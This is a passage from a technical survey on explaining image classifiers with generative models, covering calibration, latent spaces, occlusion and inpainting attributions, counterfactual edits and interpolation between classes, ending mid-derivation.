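# Explaining an image classifier by interpolating between two classes with a generative model

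## Classifiers, confidence and generative models

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as cat or dog. Measuring how often it is right takes only labelled pictures. Finding out what in a picture drives its answer is much harder, because the answer comes from millions of small arithmetic steps, and a single step rarely corresponds to anything a person would name. One approach uses a second network, called a generative model, to produce a series of images that changes gradually from one class to the other. The classifier processes each image, and a person looks at what is visibly changing where the classifier's output shifts.

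### From pixels to probabilities

A colour picture reaches the classifier as a long list of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, the list has 150,528 entries. The network transforms this list layer by layer and ends with one raw score for each class, the logit. A logit can take any value, positive or negative, so most classifiers add a last step, the softmax function, which turns the logits into probabilities. For $K$ classes with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give it in the usual form:

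$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives a picture the logits 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probability that a classifier assigns to a class is its confidence in that class.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three scores in the example would not change them. With two classes there is only one difference, $z = z_1 - z_2$, and softmax reduces to the S-shaped sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A difference of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, 4 gives 0.98 and 6 gives 0.998. Raising the difference from 0 to 2 therefore adds 0.38 to the confidence, while raising it from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02, so the confidence can look flat while the logit is still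 climbing. Partly for reasons like this, people who explain classifiers often work with the logits. *Explaining in Style* (2021), a project by Google researchers that explains classifiers with generated images, measures the effect of a visual change on the logit and shows the reader the probability.

A classifier's probabilities always sum to one, so if its only classes are cat and dog, it must divide its confidence between them even when the picture shows a bus.

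### Why confidence is not accuracy

A confidence of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right only if the classifier is calibrated, so that about 80 of every 100 predictions made at 0.8 are correct. To measure how far a network departs from this, Guo and colleagues sorted its predictions into bins by confidence and found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, is called the expected calibration error. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, an old five-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

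They attribute this to training, which rewards a high probability on the correct class. Once the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still improve its score by pushing those probabilities towards 1. In one of their runs, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse.

Newer networks can be underconfident instead. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six designs on ImageNet, a large, standard set of labelled photographs. ConvNeXt, a recent design, was underconfident, with 86.2% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.094. The older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an error of 0.038. So there is no general rule for mentally correcting a confidence value.

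Temperature scaling is a simple correction that multiplies all logits by one positive number, chosen on held-out images. It reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016. The class with the largest logit stays the same, so no decision changes. But scaling does change how steeply the confidence rises and falls between two classes, so a steep rise on a plot may be due as much to the scale of the logits as to anything in the images.

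Calibration also depends on the images. Minderer and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that after temperature scaling, the calibration error of every model they examined tended to rise as the test images became less like the training images. Hekler and colleagues found that before any such correction, the error of recent designs fell by 0.022 to 0.037 on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set. These results are compatible because unfamiliar images raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly offsets the error of an underconfident network. Generated images are also unfamiliar to the classifier. An image halfway between a cat and a dog adds a further problem because it has no correct label, so a confidence of 0.6 on it can't be compared with an accuracy.

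Confidence can still be useful for explaining a classifier. The aim is to learn what changes the confidence, which doesn't require the confidence to be a good estimate of anything. In *Generative Example-Based Explanations*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) take roughly this view. They accept that the output may be an unreliable guide to certainty, but still consider it good enough for comparing images under the same classifier.

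### Generators and their latent spaces

A generator is a model $G$ that turns a vector of numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The vectors it accepts form its latent space. BigGAN, a well-known generator, turns a vector of 128 numbers into an image of 128 by 128 pixels, which takes 49,152 numbers to describe. A small movement in latent space makes a small change in the image. Changing a single entry of the vector may still alter several visible properties at once, such as the fur, the pose and the background.

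The main kinds of generative model differ in how they learn this mapping and in what serves as the latent vector.

The variational autoencoder comes from Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. It consists of an encoder, which turns an image into a small Gaussian cloud of latent vectors, and a decoder, which turns a vector drawn from that cloud back into an image. Training maximises

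$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's cloud for image $x$ and $p(z)$ is a standard Gaussian centred on zero. The left-hand term rewards a good reconstruction. The term after the minus sign measures how far each cloud departs from the standard Gaussian, and it keeps the clouds of different images crowded around the same centre. A vector between two images then has a fair chance of decoding into something that looks like an image too.

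In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, two networks train against each other. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the generator to counterfeiters and its opponent, the discriminator, to the police. The discriminator $D$ outputs the probability that an image is real, and the pair plays the game

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

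In theory the game ends when the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones and $D$ outputs ½ everywhere. In practice the generator may map many different vectors to the same picture and lose much of the variety in the data, possibly including the property the classifier responds to. The same paper already shows a small interpolation between two points in latent space, in which a handwritten 1 turns step by step into a 5. StyleGAN, a later family of models, first converts the random vector into style vectors that act at different layers of the generator, from coarse layout to fine detail, so it has more than one latent space to move in.

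A diffusion model learns to remove noise. It is trained by adding random noise of varying strength to real images and adjusting a network to estimate that noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, removing a little noise each time. The starting noise has as many entries as the image, so it is a much larger latent vector than a GAN's. The original procedure also adds fresh noise at each step, so the same starting noise can produce different images. Deterministic variants leave out the fresh noise. Latent diffusion models run the whole process on the compressed codes of an autoencoder instead of on pixels.

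A flow-matching model also turns noise into an image, by following a learned velocity. In the simplest version, each training step draws a noise sample $x_0$ and a real image $x_1$, picks a point $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$ on the straight line between them, and trains the network to predict the velocity $x_1 - x_0$ from $x_t$ and $t$. Generation starts at a noise sample and follows the predicted velocities from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$. It adds no further noise, so each starting point leads to one image.

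### Bringing a real image into latent space

Explaining a classifier's decision on a real photograph requires a latent vector for that photograph. A variational autoencoder has an encoder for this. A flow-matching model can run its path backwards from image to noise, and a deterministic diffusion model can do so approximately. A GAN has no such reverse route, as Creswell and Bharath (2018), in *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network*, point out, and one has to search for the vector. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GAN Inversion*, write the search as

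$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \; \ell(G(z), x)$$

where $\ell$ measures the difference between the generated image and the real image $x$, either pixel by pixel or in terms of features that another network extracts. One can train an encoder to guess $z^*$ in a single pass, which is fast but sometimes loses details, including the identity of a face. Direct optimisation of $z$ for each image reproduces the picture better and costs far more computing time. Hybrid methods start from the encoder's guess and refine it.

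The reconstruction is rarely perfect, and lost detail that would not matter for photo editing can undermine an explanation. If inversion drops a faint spot on a retina and the classifier depends on that spot, the explanation will describe the classifier's output for a different image. The obvious check is to compare the classifier's confidence on the original and the reconstruction.

### The data manifold

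Almost every possible array of pixels looks like static. The manifold hypothesis is that realistic images lie on or near a smooth, curved surface within the space of all pixel arrays, and that this surface, called the data manifold, has far fewer dimensions than the space itself.

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated how few dimensions this surface has. Their method uses the distances from each image to its nearest neighbours, because the number of neighbours grows faster with distance when the surface has more dimensions. For ImageNet, with its 150,528 numbers per image, they estimated 26 to 43 dimensions, depending on how many neighbours they counted. To test the method, they had BigGAN generate dogs of one breed while varying only 10 entries of the latent vector, and the estimates settled near 10. This is reasonably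 good support for the order of magnitude, but it does not prove that real photographs form a manifold, a hypothesis that Pope and colleagues themselves call controversial.

Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, argue that generative models that can learn a low-dimensional manifold, such as diffusion models, tend to produce better images. A good generator in effect maps the manifold. *Deep Learning and Synthetic Media* (2022) notes that natural images may lie on several separate manifolds rather than a single connected one. If cats and dogs lie on separate manifolds, any continuous path from a cat to a dog must pass through unrealistic images.

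### Counterfactual images and adversarial examples

A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have altered a decision: with a higher salary, the bank's program would have granted the loan. Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, brought the idea to machine learning. To find such a change, one looks for a new input $x'$ that minimises

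$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $f(x')$ is the model's output, $y'$ the output one wants, $d$ a distance from the original $x$, and $\lambda$ a weight between the two aims. For loans this works well. For images, the same search over pixels usually ends in an adversarial example: thousands of tiny changes that nobody can see or interpret, and a classifier that now assigns high confidence to the wrong class. Wachter and colleagues remarked that an adversarial perturbation is essentially "a counterfactual by a different name".

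Researchers disagree about whether counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, regard them as formally equivalent but different in meaning, because people understand a feature such as salary but not a pixel value. Vaeth and colleagues use the data manifold to distinguish them. In their definitions, both kinds of image lie close to the original and receive the target class, but the counterfactual has a high probability under the distribution of real data and the adversarial example has a low one. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objects to such criteria because attackers can also make realistic adversarial examples. He argues that an adversarial example must be one the classifier gets wrong. With a perfect classifier, one could still find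 the nearest 9 to a given handwritten 3, which would be a counterfactual, but no adversarial examples would exist.

Freiesleben's criterion is better suited to defending a system than to explaining one. Suppose a classifier labels a realistic picture of a cat with enlarged pupils as a dog. The label is wrong, so by his definition the picture is adversarial if it stays close to the original, yet it is very informative because it shows that the classifier depends on pupil size. For explanation, it is therefore more useful to distinguish counterfactual images from adversarial ones by their realism. A counterfactual image stays on or near the data manifold and differs from the original in a way a person can see. A generator helps enforce this because the search runs over latent vectors instead of pixels and can return only images the generator can make, though how well this works depends on the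 quality of the generator.

Closeness to the original image still matters on the manifold. An arbitrary photograph of a dog is realistic and gets the label dog, but it differs from the cat image in so many ways that it doesn't show which difference changed the label.

### What a heatmap shows

The most common visual explanation of a classifier is a heatmap, or saliency map, which marks in colour the regions of the image that influenced the decision. A simple version computes, for each pixel, how much the logit of a class would change if the pixel's value changed slightly. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, derives a coarser map from a late layer of the network. Other methods cover or replace parts of the image and record how the classifier's output changes.

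Such a map is good at showing which object mattered. It can reveal, for example, that a horse classifier depends on a caption in the corner of the photograph. But it gives only one number for each position, while size and shape are relations among many pixels, and colour is one of several properties that can vary at the same spot. If the map for a cat highlights the eyes, the classifier may be responding to pupil size, iris colour, the slant of the lids or a reflection, and the map would look much the same in each case. Some maps carry a sign that indicates whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. Even these don't show which way a property such as pupil size affects the score, because enlarging a pupil darkens some pixels and leaves most of the others unchanged.

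*Explaining in Style* gives an example of the kind of statement that is missing: if the pupils were larger, the probability of "cat" would fall by 10%. This statement names a property, the direction of the change and the size of its effect, and a viewer can check it by looking at the altered picture. The methods that use generative models are all meant to produce statements like this, which describe the visible properties a classifier responds to and the direction of each response.

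## Feature attribution by editing the input

Covering part of a picture to make a heatmap tests the classifier, and the result depends on what replaces the covered part. Researchers have used grey, blur, content from a generative model, pieces of other photographs and edits described in words, and these don't all give the same result.

### Covering part of the picture

A network that labels a photograph "dog" may have found the dog, or it may be responding to the lawn. To find out which, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across the image, ran the classifier at each position and recorded the probability of the correct class. If $f(x)$ is the confidence in that class on image $x$, and $x_{-i}$ is the same image with patch $i$ covered, the attribution of the patch is the drop

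$$A_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i})$$

Suppose a classifier gives a picture of a dog beside a ball a confidence of 0.90 for "dog". Covering the dog's face lowers the confidence to 0.30, so the face gets an attribution of 0.60. Covering only the ball lowers it to 0.88, so the ball gets 0.02. Covering only a chair in the background raises it to 0.93, so the chair gets −0.03, meaning that its presence slightly lowered the confidence for "dog".

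One of Zeiler and Fergus's pictures showed a Pomeranian and a tennis ball. For most positions of the grey square, the top label stayed "Pomeranian", but when the square hid the dog's face and not the ball, the top label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in a late layer of the network responded to the lettering on the bodywork, yet the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. Strong internal features therefore don't reliably show which parts of a picture most affect the output, so the effect on the output has to be measured directly.

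The method is slow. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, moved a patch 29 pixels wide in steps of 3 pixels over an image of 224 by 224, so each heatmap took 4,356 runs of the classifier. The method is also somewhat arbitrary, because a different patch size can give a quite different map. Covering one place at a time also misses evidence that occurs twice. If the classifier can recognise a dog from either eye, covering each eye in turn doesn't lower its score for "dog", and the eyes wrongly appear unimportant in the map. LIME, another widely used method, partly deals with this by greying out random combinations of irregular segments and estimating each segment's contribution to the score from many such images.

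### Searching for a mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, let an optimiser choose the region. Their mask $m$ gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the pixel alone and 0 deletes it. Deleting can mean replacing the pixel with an average colour, replacing it with random noise or blurring it. With $\Phi(x, m)$ as the image after deletion, they look for the mask that minimises

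$$\lambda_1 \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta \;+\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f_c(\Phi(x_\tau, m))\big]$$

The term with $\lambda_1$ adds up how much the mask deletes, which keeps the region small. The term with $\lambda_2$ adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, so it is larger for a ragged or speckled mask than for a smooth one. The remaining term is the classifier's probability for class $c$, averaged over copies $x_\tau$ of the image shifted by a few pixels. Minimising the sum gives a small, smooth region whose deletion lowers this probability.

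The smoothness penalty and the random shifts are meant to prevent masks that lower the classifier's score as an adversarial example does, with patterns that would never occur in a photograph. A plain search produced such masks. For a photograph of a cup, an early version of the mask had elaborate swirls along the rim. For another picture, it added sharp edges to the sky instead of deleting the pole. Fong and Vedaldi also optimised a coarse 28 by 28 mask and enlarged it, which leaves less room for such patterns. However, the method handles very small objects poorly, which they attribute to the two penalties.

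Their best-known finding is that the mask for a picture labelled "chocolate sauce" unexpectedly covered the spoon rather than the jar of sauce. They then edited the picture by hand and confirmed that hiding the spoon lowered the score more than hiding the jar. They guessed that ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars, and the images they looked through seemed to support this. In a picture of a truck, a competing heatmap method had highlighted the rear bumper, but blurring a box around the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850, so the bumper was not supporting the label. Across 3,558 pictures of 76 kinds of animal, the masks deleted eyes more strongly than feet.

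They compared their method with other heatmaps by blurring a box around the region each one marked. Their method suppressed the class with the smallest box on average. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since they had optimised the masks for nearly the same thing. The spoon and bumper examples are more convincing because anyone can repeat the edit and see what the classifier does.

### Unnatural patches

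A photograph with a grey square in it is unlike anything in the classifier's training set, so when the confidence falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the square itself. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) object that all such fills, including blur and noise, show how the classifier responds to images outside its training distribution, which is rarely what anyone wants to know.

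Agarwal and Nguyen show how large the effect can be. A classifier gave a photograph of a freight car a probability of 0.832 for the right class. Covering part of the car with a grey patch lowered this to 0.391, while greying out much of the background and leaving the car visible lowered it to 0.003. If these drops measured importance, the background would matter more than the freight car. The grey images that LIME produces had a similar problem. Agarwal and Nguyen made 500 of them from each of 200 photographs, and about a fifth received one of three labels: jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-woods, a mushroom.

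Blur has the opposite weakness, because it can leave too much behind. In 1,000 photographs of birds, Agarwal and Nguyen replaced the whole bird in different ways and checked how often a classifier still named the species. It was right on 92.3% of the original photographs, 26.4% after blurring, 13.3% after greying out and 4.4% after replacing the bird with random noise. Noise may lower accuracy by confusing the classifier, though, and accuracy alone can't distinguish that from a clean removal.

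### Filling the hole with a generative model

The reply was to put something plausible in the hole. An inpainting model, or inpainter, is a generative model that takes a picture with a missing region and invents content that fits the surroundings. Chang and colleagues use one to approximate the classifier's output when it cannot see a region $r$:

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\big[\,p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, x_r)\,\big]$$

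Here $x_r$ is the pixels in the region and $x_{\setminus r}$ is all the others. The formula averages the classifier's probabilities over many plausible ways of filling the region. Their method, FIDO, learns a probability of keeping each pixel and searches for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the class when the inpainter fills in the rest. It scores the class by the log-odds, $\log p - \log(1-p)$, instead of the probability.

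The resulting maps were more compact and had fewer stray marks away from the object. Lowering the classifier's score by a given amount took fewer replaced pixels with FIDO's map than with the alternatives. This test used the same inpainter to replace the pixels, which may have favoured FIDO's map, though maps made with two other generative fills also did better than those made with grey, blur or noise. The maps were poor at outlining objects. A box drawn around the marked pixels missed the object in 57.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 51.6% when FIDO used blur and 46.9% for a fixed box in the centre of every picture. Chang and colleagues reply that there is no reason for a map of what the classifier needs to match a box that people drew around the whole object, which seems right. In a photograph of a tench, for example, their map marked part of the net around the fish.

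Agarwal and Nguyen disagree with preserving the object. The inpainter must then generate a whole background from the object alone, which it wasn't trained to do, and in their tests it painted feathers and beaks into the scenery. They instead use the inpainter to replace the object with background. They added the same inpainter to the sliding patch, to LIME and to a simplified version of Fong and Vedaldi's mask, and left each method otherwise unchanged.

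Filling the removed regions by inpainting instead of with grey made the attributions more concentrated. A large grey patch outside the box around the object still changed the probability by 0.09 on average, which produced a broad halo in the heatmap. With inpainted patches, the change was 0.04. LIME's maps also became more repeatable. For a picture of a kuvasz, a white dog, the grey images got probabilities near zero whichever segments were missing, and the map changed with every random seed. The inpainted images mostly kept a high probability unless the dog's eye was missing, so the maps highlighted the eye. The maps still depended somewhat on the seed, and the original LIME was often more repeatable on pictures of birds and medium-sized objects.

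The gains on standard scores were modest. The error in locating objects fell from 41.9% to 38.95% for the sliding patch and from 28.05% to 26.55% for LIME. For the mask, it fell from 29.35% to 24.4% when Agarwal and Nguyen simplified the search, and then to 24.03% when they added the inpainter, so most of that improvement came from the simpler search.

Filling also changes what an attribution means. When a patch hid part of the freight car, the inpainter completed the car, and the probability fell less than it had under grey. An inpainter that can reconstruct a wheel from the rest of a car will restore it, so the wheel gets a low attribution even if the classifier depends heavily on wheels. High attributions go to parts that the classifier uses and that the inpainter cannot reconstruct from their surroundings. This makes them the wrong measure for finding out whether the classifier uses wheels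 at all. As Chang and colleagues acknowledge, the results are also limited by how well the inpainter models real images.

### Borrowing regions from another class

Deleting a bird's beak from an image may show that the beak matters, but not what sort of beak would have changed the label. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) therefore replaces regions instead of removing them. It takes a query image $I$ and a distractor image $I'$ that the classifier assigns to different classes, and looks for the fewest regions of $I'$ that, when copied into $I$, would change its label to that of $I'$.

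They make the replacement inside the network. Its convolutional layers turn an image into a grid of feature vectors $h(I)$, with 7 by 7 cells in the case of their bird classifier. The edited grid is

$$h(I^*) = (1 - a) \circ h(I) + a \circ P\,h(I')$$

where $a$ is 1 for the cells to replace and 0 elsewhere, and $P$ rearranges the cells of the distractor so that any cell can go anywhere. Trying every combination would take far too long. The search tests all 2,401 pairs of one query cell and one distractor cell, keeps the pair that most raises the probability of the other class, and repeats until the label changes.

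For handwritten digits, this took 2.67 replacements on average. For birds, it took 5.3 when the two species had similar attributes and 7.4 when Goyal and colleagues picked the other species at random. The most important cell in the query image was the same in 78% of comparisons between distractor images of one class, but in only 42% of comparisons between distractor images of different classes. An explanation of "why this species and not that one" should change with the second species, because different features distinguish the bird from different species.

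The method matches parts poorly. The chosen regions lay on the bird 97% of the time, but the two regions of a pair showed the same body part only 20% of the time. In one example the search replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. Goyal and colleagues also print composite pictures with the borrowed region pasted in, but only as illustrations, and the classifier never processed them. Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, require both regions to contain the same part and draw on several distractor images at once. They report that their explanations are 27% more consistent in matching parts on three datasets of fine distinctions, such as bird species, and that their search is about ten times faster.

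Goyal and colleagues tested their explanations by using them to teach graduate students to tell pairs of bird species apart, in a study with 26 participants. Students got 78.8% of the test pictures right after seeing these explanations, compared with 74.3% after seeing Grad-CAM heatmaps and 71.1% without explanations. The difference from Grad-CAM was significant only at the 51% confidence level, so the study gives no real reason to prefer one over the other.

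In *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019) object to all these methods, from occlusion to borrowed patches, because pixel and patch edits may still look unnatural. They add that marking regions helps little when a disease alters large parts of a scan. Their method gradually changes the whole image from one class towards the other.

### Editing by instruction

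Image editors that follow written instructions allow a different kind of test, in which the user names the object or property to change, whatever region it occupies. For example, the user can ask the editor to turn a yellow traffic light green and leave the rest of the street unchanged.

*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) uses such edits to test the explanations that vision-language models give for their answers. A vision-language model answers a question about a picture and explains its answer in words, and a language model extracts the visual concepts that the explanation cites. For each concept, an editor produces a version of the picture in which only that concept differs, and the vision-language model answers the same question about the new picture. A language model acting as judge gives one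 point if the new answer fits the edit and one if the new explanation reflects it. It then multiplies the two scores, so a concept scores only if it meets both conditions.

On 120 pairs of pictures and questions, average scores ranged from 0.435 for Llama 3.2 Vision to 0.674 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. By this measure, even the best model's explanations failed about a third of the time. The scores depend heavily on the judge. When Ding and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Qwen3-235B for extracting concepts and judging, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell to 0.555, about what two of the open models scored under the original judge. Changing the image editor changed that score by no more than 0.03.

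A faithful model can also get a low score. Suppose a model answers "doctor" and cites both the white coat and the stethoscope. If the editor turns the stethoscope into headphones, the coat may still be enough to justify the answer. The judge also relies on the description of the edit, so if the editor failed to carry it out, a model that correctly describes the unchanged picture looks unfaithful.

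*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a later test of the same kind, with newer editors and an added check on whether the edit succeeded. A detector and a segmentation model outline the region that the edit should affect. The program then aligns the original and edited pictures, so that a slight shift of the whole scene doesn't count, and measures how much of the change in colour and structure falls inside the outline.

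The clearest evidence of how often edits fail comes from a test on image classifiers in *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026). The paper studies shortcuts, which are features such as a background or a watermark that appear with a class in the training pictures but aren't part of the object. Its pilot study compared three ways of changing these features on 200 pictures from each dataset. An edit counted as usable if an automatic validator accepted it, separate detectors found the intended change and the main object was intact. InstructPix2Pix, an editor that follows instructions, produced usable edits only 4.8% of the time. Pasting the original object back afterwards raised this to 28.3%. Stable Diffusion 1.5, restricted to repainting the area outside the object, reached 38.8%. Without the checks, an audit would mostly have measured the classifier's response to failed edits. Both models date from 2022,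 and current editors probably do better.

*Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of models that grade edited images, points out that similarity scores measure how much a picture changed but not whether the edit did what the instruction asked. *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026) gives a vision-language model the original picture, the edited one and the instruction, and has it classify every visible difference by whether the instruction covers it. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which tests classifiers by removing visual cues, also inspects the edits by eye. For each dataset and each way of removing a cue, it checks 100 random pairs for faults such as a damaged object, a cue that is still visible, a new object or a halo along the edge. If more than 5% fail, it revises the settings and repeats the audit before the main analysis.

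### Choosing what to edit

The advantage of a checked edit over an interpolation between two classes is that the analyst knows what changed. On a path from a cat to a dog, the pupils, muzzle and fur may all change over the same few images, so the confidence curve doesn't show which of them mattered. If an editor enlarges only the pupils and the confidence in "cat" falls, the change in the pupils caused the drop.

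Testing a feature such as pupil size by editing it requires someone to think of that feature first. Few people would have thought to test a spoon as a feature for chocolate sauce. Fong and Vedaldi's mask found it because the search covered the whole picture, but such a mask could not have found pupil size, which is not a region. Interpolation can reveal a visible change that nobody had listed, and so can methods that use the classifier to guide a diffusion or flow model towards an edit, or that vary single latent coordinates.

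*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) automates the guessing of which features matter by giving an agent tools for experimenting on a classifier. One tool returns the 15 ImageNet pictures with the highest confidence for a class. Others generate pictures from a description or edit an existing picture by instruction, and return the classifier's score for each. The agent can propose a feature and test it by changing one aspect of a picture at a time. The top 15 pictures are useful for finding features to test, but they mainly show what raises the confidence. They may all lack a feature that lowers it, or one that matters only in unusual pictures.

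## Interpolating between two classes and reading the confidence curve

Interpolation between two classes needs no list of features to test. In its basic form, the classifier has no influence on the path and only scores the images along it. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the endpoints, for example a picture that the classifier confidently labels "cat" and one that it confidently labels "dog".
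2. Get a latent vector for each endpoint, $z_0$ and $z_1$. A generated picture already has one, and a photograph needs inversion.
3. Choose positions $t$ from 0 to 1 and compute a latent vector $z(t)$ for each.
4. Generate the images $x(t) = G(z(t))$.
5. Run the classifier on every image and record its logits and probabilities.
6. Plot the confidence in one class against $t$, with the images underneath.

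In the simplest case, the confidence in "dog" stays low, rises and then stays high. The person reading the plot compares the images from before and after the rise.

How closely to space the images depends on how fast the logits change along the path. With two classes, the confidence rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as the difference between the logits grows by 4.4. If that difference climbs steadily from −20 to 20, this rise takes up 11% of the path, and a series of 11 evenly spaced images has only one or two in it. It therefore makes sense to run a coarse series first and then add images where the confidence changes most. *Human-in-the-loop model explanation via verbatim boundary identification in generated neighborhoods* (2021) lets the user set the step length. Its path runs between two examples on opposite sides of the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, and passes through the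 image that the user wants explained. It recommends fairly large steps so that the images on the two sides look clearly different, although more properties then change from one image to the next.

### Linear and spherical interpolation

The simplest path is a straight line:

$$z(t) = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,z_1$$

Linear interpolation can make the latent vectors in the middle too short for the generator. Many generators draw every entry of the latent vector from a standard Gaussian. With $d$ entries, the squared length is a sum of $d$ squares that average 1, so the length is close to $\sqrt{d}$. For 512 entries, a common size, that is about 22.6, and random vectors rarely differ from it by more than 2. Each entry of the midpoint, however, is the average of two independent Gaussian numbers, so its variance is ½ instead of 1. The midpoint's length is therefore about $\sqrt{256} = 16$, and the generator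 was almost never trained on vectors that short.

White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, makes the same point for 100 entries, where the length falls from about 10 to 7, and proposes spherical interpolation instead:

$$z(t) = \frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_0 + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,z_1$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between $z_0$ and $z_1$. Two independent vectors with 512 entries are nearly at right angles, so at the midpoint each gets a weight of about 0.71 instead of 0.5, and the length stays near 22.6. White shows pairs of series with the same endpoints, and the straight paths give weaker images in the middle. If the endpoints differ in length, one can interpolate the directions spherically and the lengths linearly, as *From Pixels, Without Pre-training* (2026) does.

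Short vectors affect the images differently depending on the generator. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) kept the entries of the latent vector close to zero in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, the paper that introduced BigGAN. This improved the individual images but reduced their variety, because the images moved towards the most typical ones. Some of their larger models produced saturated, damaged images instead. On a straight path, the images may therefore drift towards a typical picture and back, and this drift may change the classifier's confidence.

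White warns that a latent space can contain "dead zones" that training never filled, even at the right distance from zero, so spherical interpolation can still cross them. *Projected Coupled Diffusion for Test-Time Constrained Joint Generation* (2025) found that linear interpolation between face images was reliable only when the faces had a similar structure and position, and that spherical interpolation still needed close alignment. The argument about length assumes Gaussian vectors, so it gives no reason to avoid straight lines between StyleGAN's style vectors, which need not be Gaussian.

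### Blending only the class vector

A class-conditional generator takes a class vector $c$ in addition to the random vector $z$. BigGAN has a class vector of 128 numbers for each class. Every block of the generator receives this vector together with a part of $z$, and the two determine how the block scales and shifts its features. One can therefore hold $z$ fixed and blend only the class vectors:

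$$x(t) = G\big(z,\; (1-t)\,c_0 + t\,c_1\big)$$

*BigGanEx*, an article in The Gradient about experiments with the model, describes the same method for combining two classes, with equal weights for an even mixture.

The main advantage is that the pose tends to stay the same. Brock and colleagues report that it frequently does so throughout the series. In the animations in *BigGAN interpolations*, Sanderson also saw quite different animals keep the same pose, and a cat's eyes turn into a dog's eyes. When he changed the latent vector as well, the pose changed. Keeping the pose the same helps explain a classifier because it removes many irrelevant differences. Two unrelated photographs may differ in head position and lighting as well as species, and each of these could affect the confidence. Researchers have also blended class vectors to compare types of tumour.

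Changing the class vector $c$ while keeping $z$ fixed can change more than the species. One of Brock and colleagues' series shows that whether a picture is greyscale depends on $z$ and $c$ together, so the picture can gain or lose its colour. Whatever usually appears with a class in the training pictures, such as a lawn behind a dog, can change too.

Interpolated images also call for caution because the generator is trained only on whole classes, never mixtures. Hoang (2023), in *Generating airshower images for the VERITAS telescopes with conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, found that images near the midpoint between two classes looked physically impossible, and attributes this to training labels that contained only zeros and ones. A path between two random vectors within one class looked smoother and more plausible, because training had covered that space densely. *Generalised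 gravitational burst generation with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), which blends five classes of simulated signal, adds that such hybrids depend on the generator having learned how the classes are related.

Newer generators can also interpolate between classes, in different ways. *Sphere Encoder 2* (2026) interpolates spherically between two class vectors while keeping the random point fixed. *Generative Anchored Fields* (2025) gives each class its own output head and blends the heads, and its sample pictures show smooth, coherent transitions between kinds of animal. *From Pixels, Without Pre-training* blends learned descriptions of two real images, but notes that the pictures between two classes may not show plausible objects.

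### What determines the slope

Let $f$ be the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "cat", and let $s(t) = f(G(z(t)))$ be its value along the path. The chain rule gives its slope:

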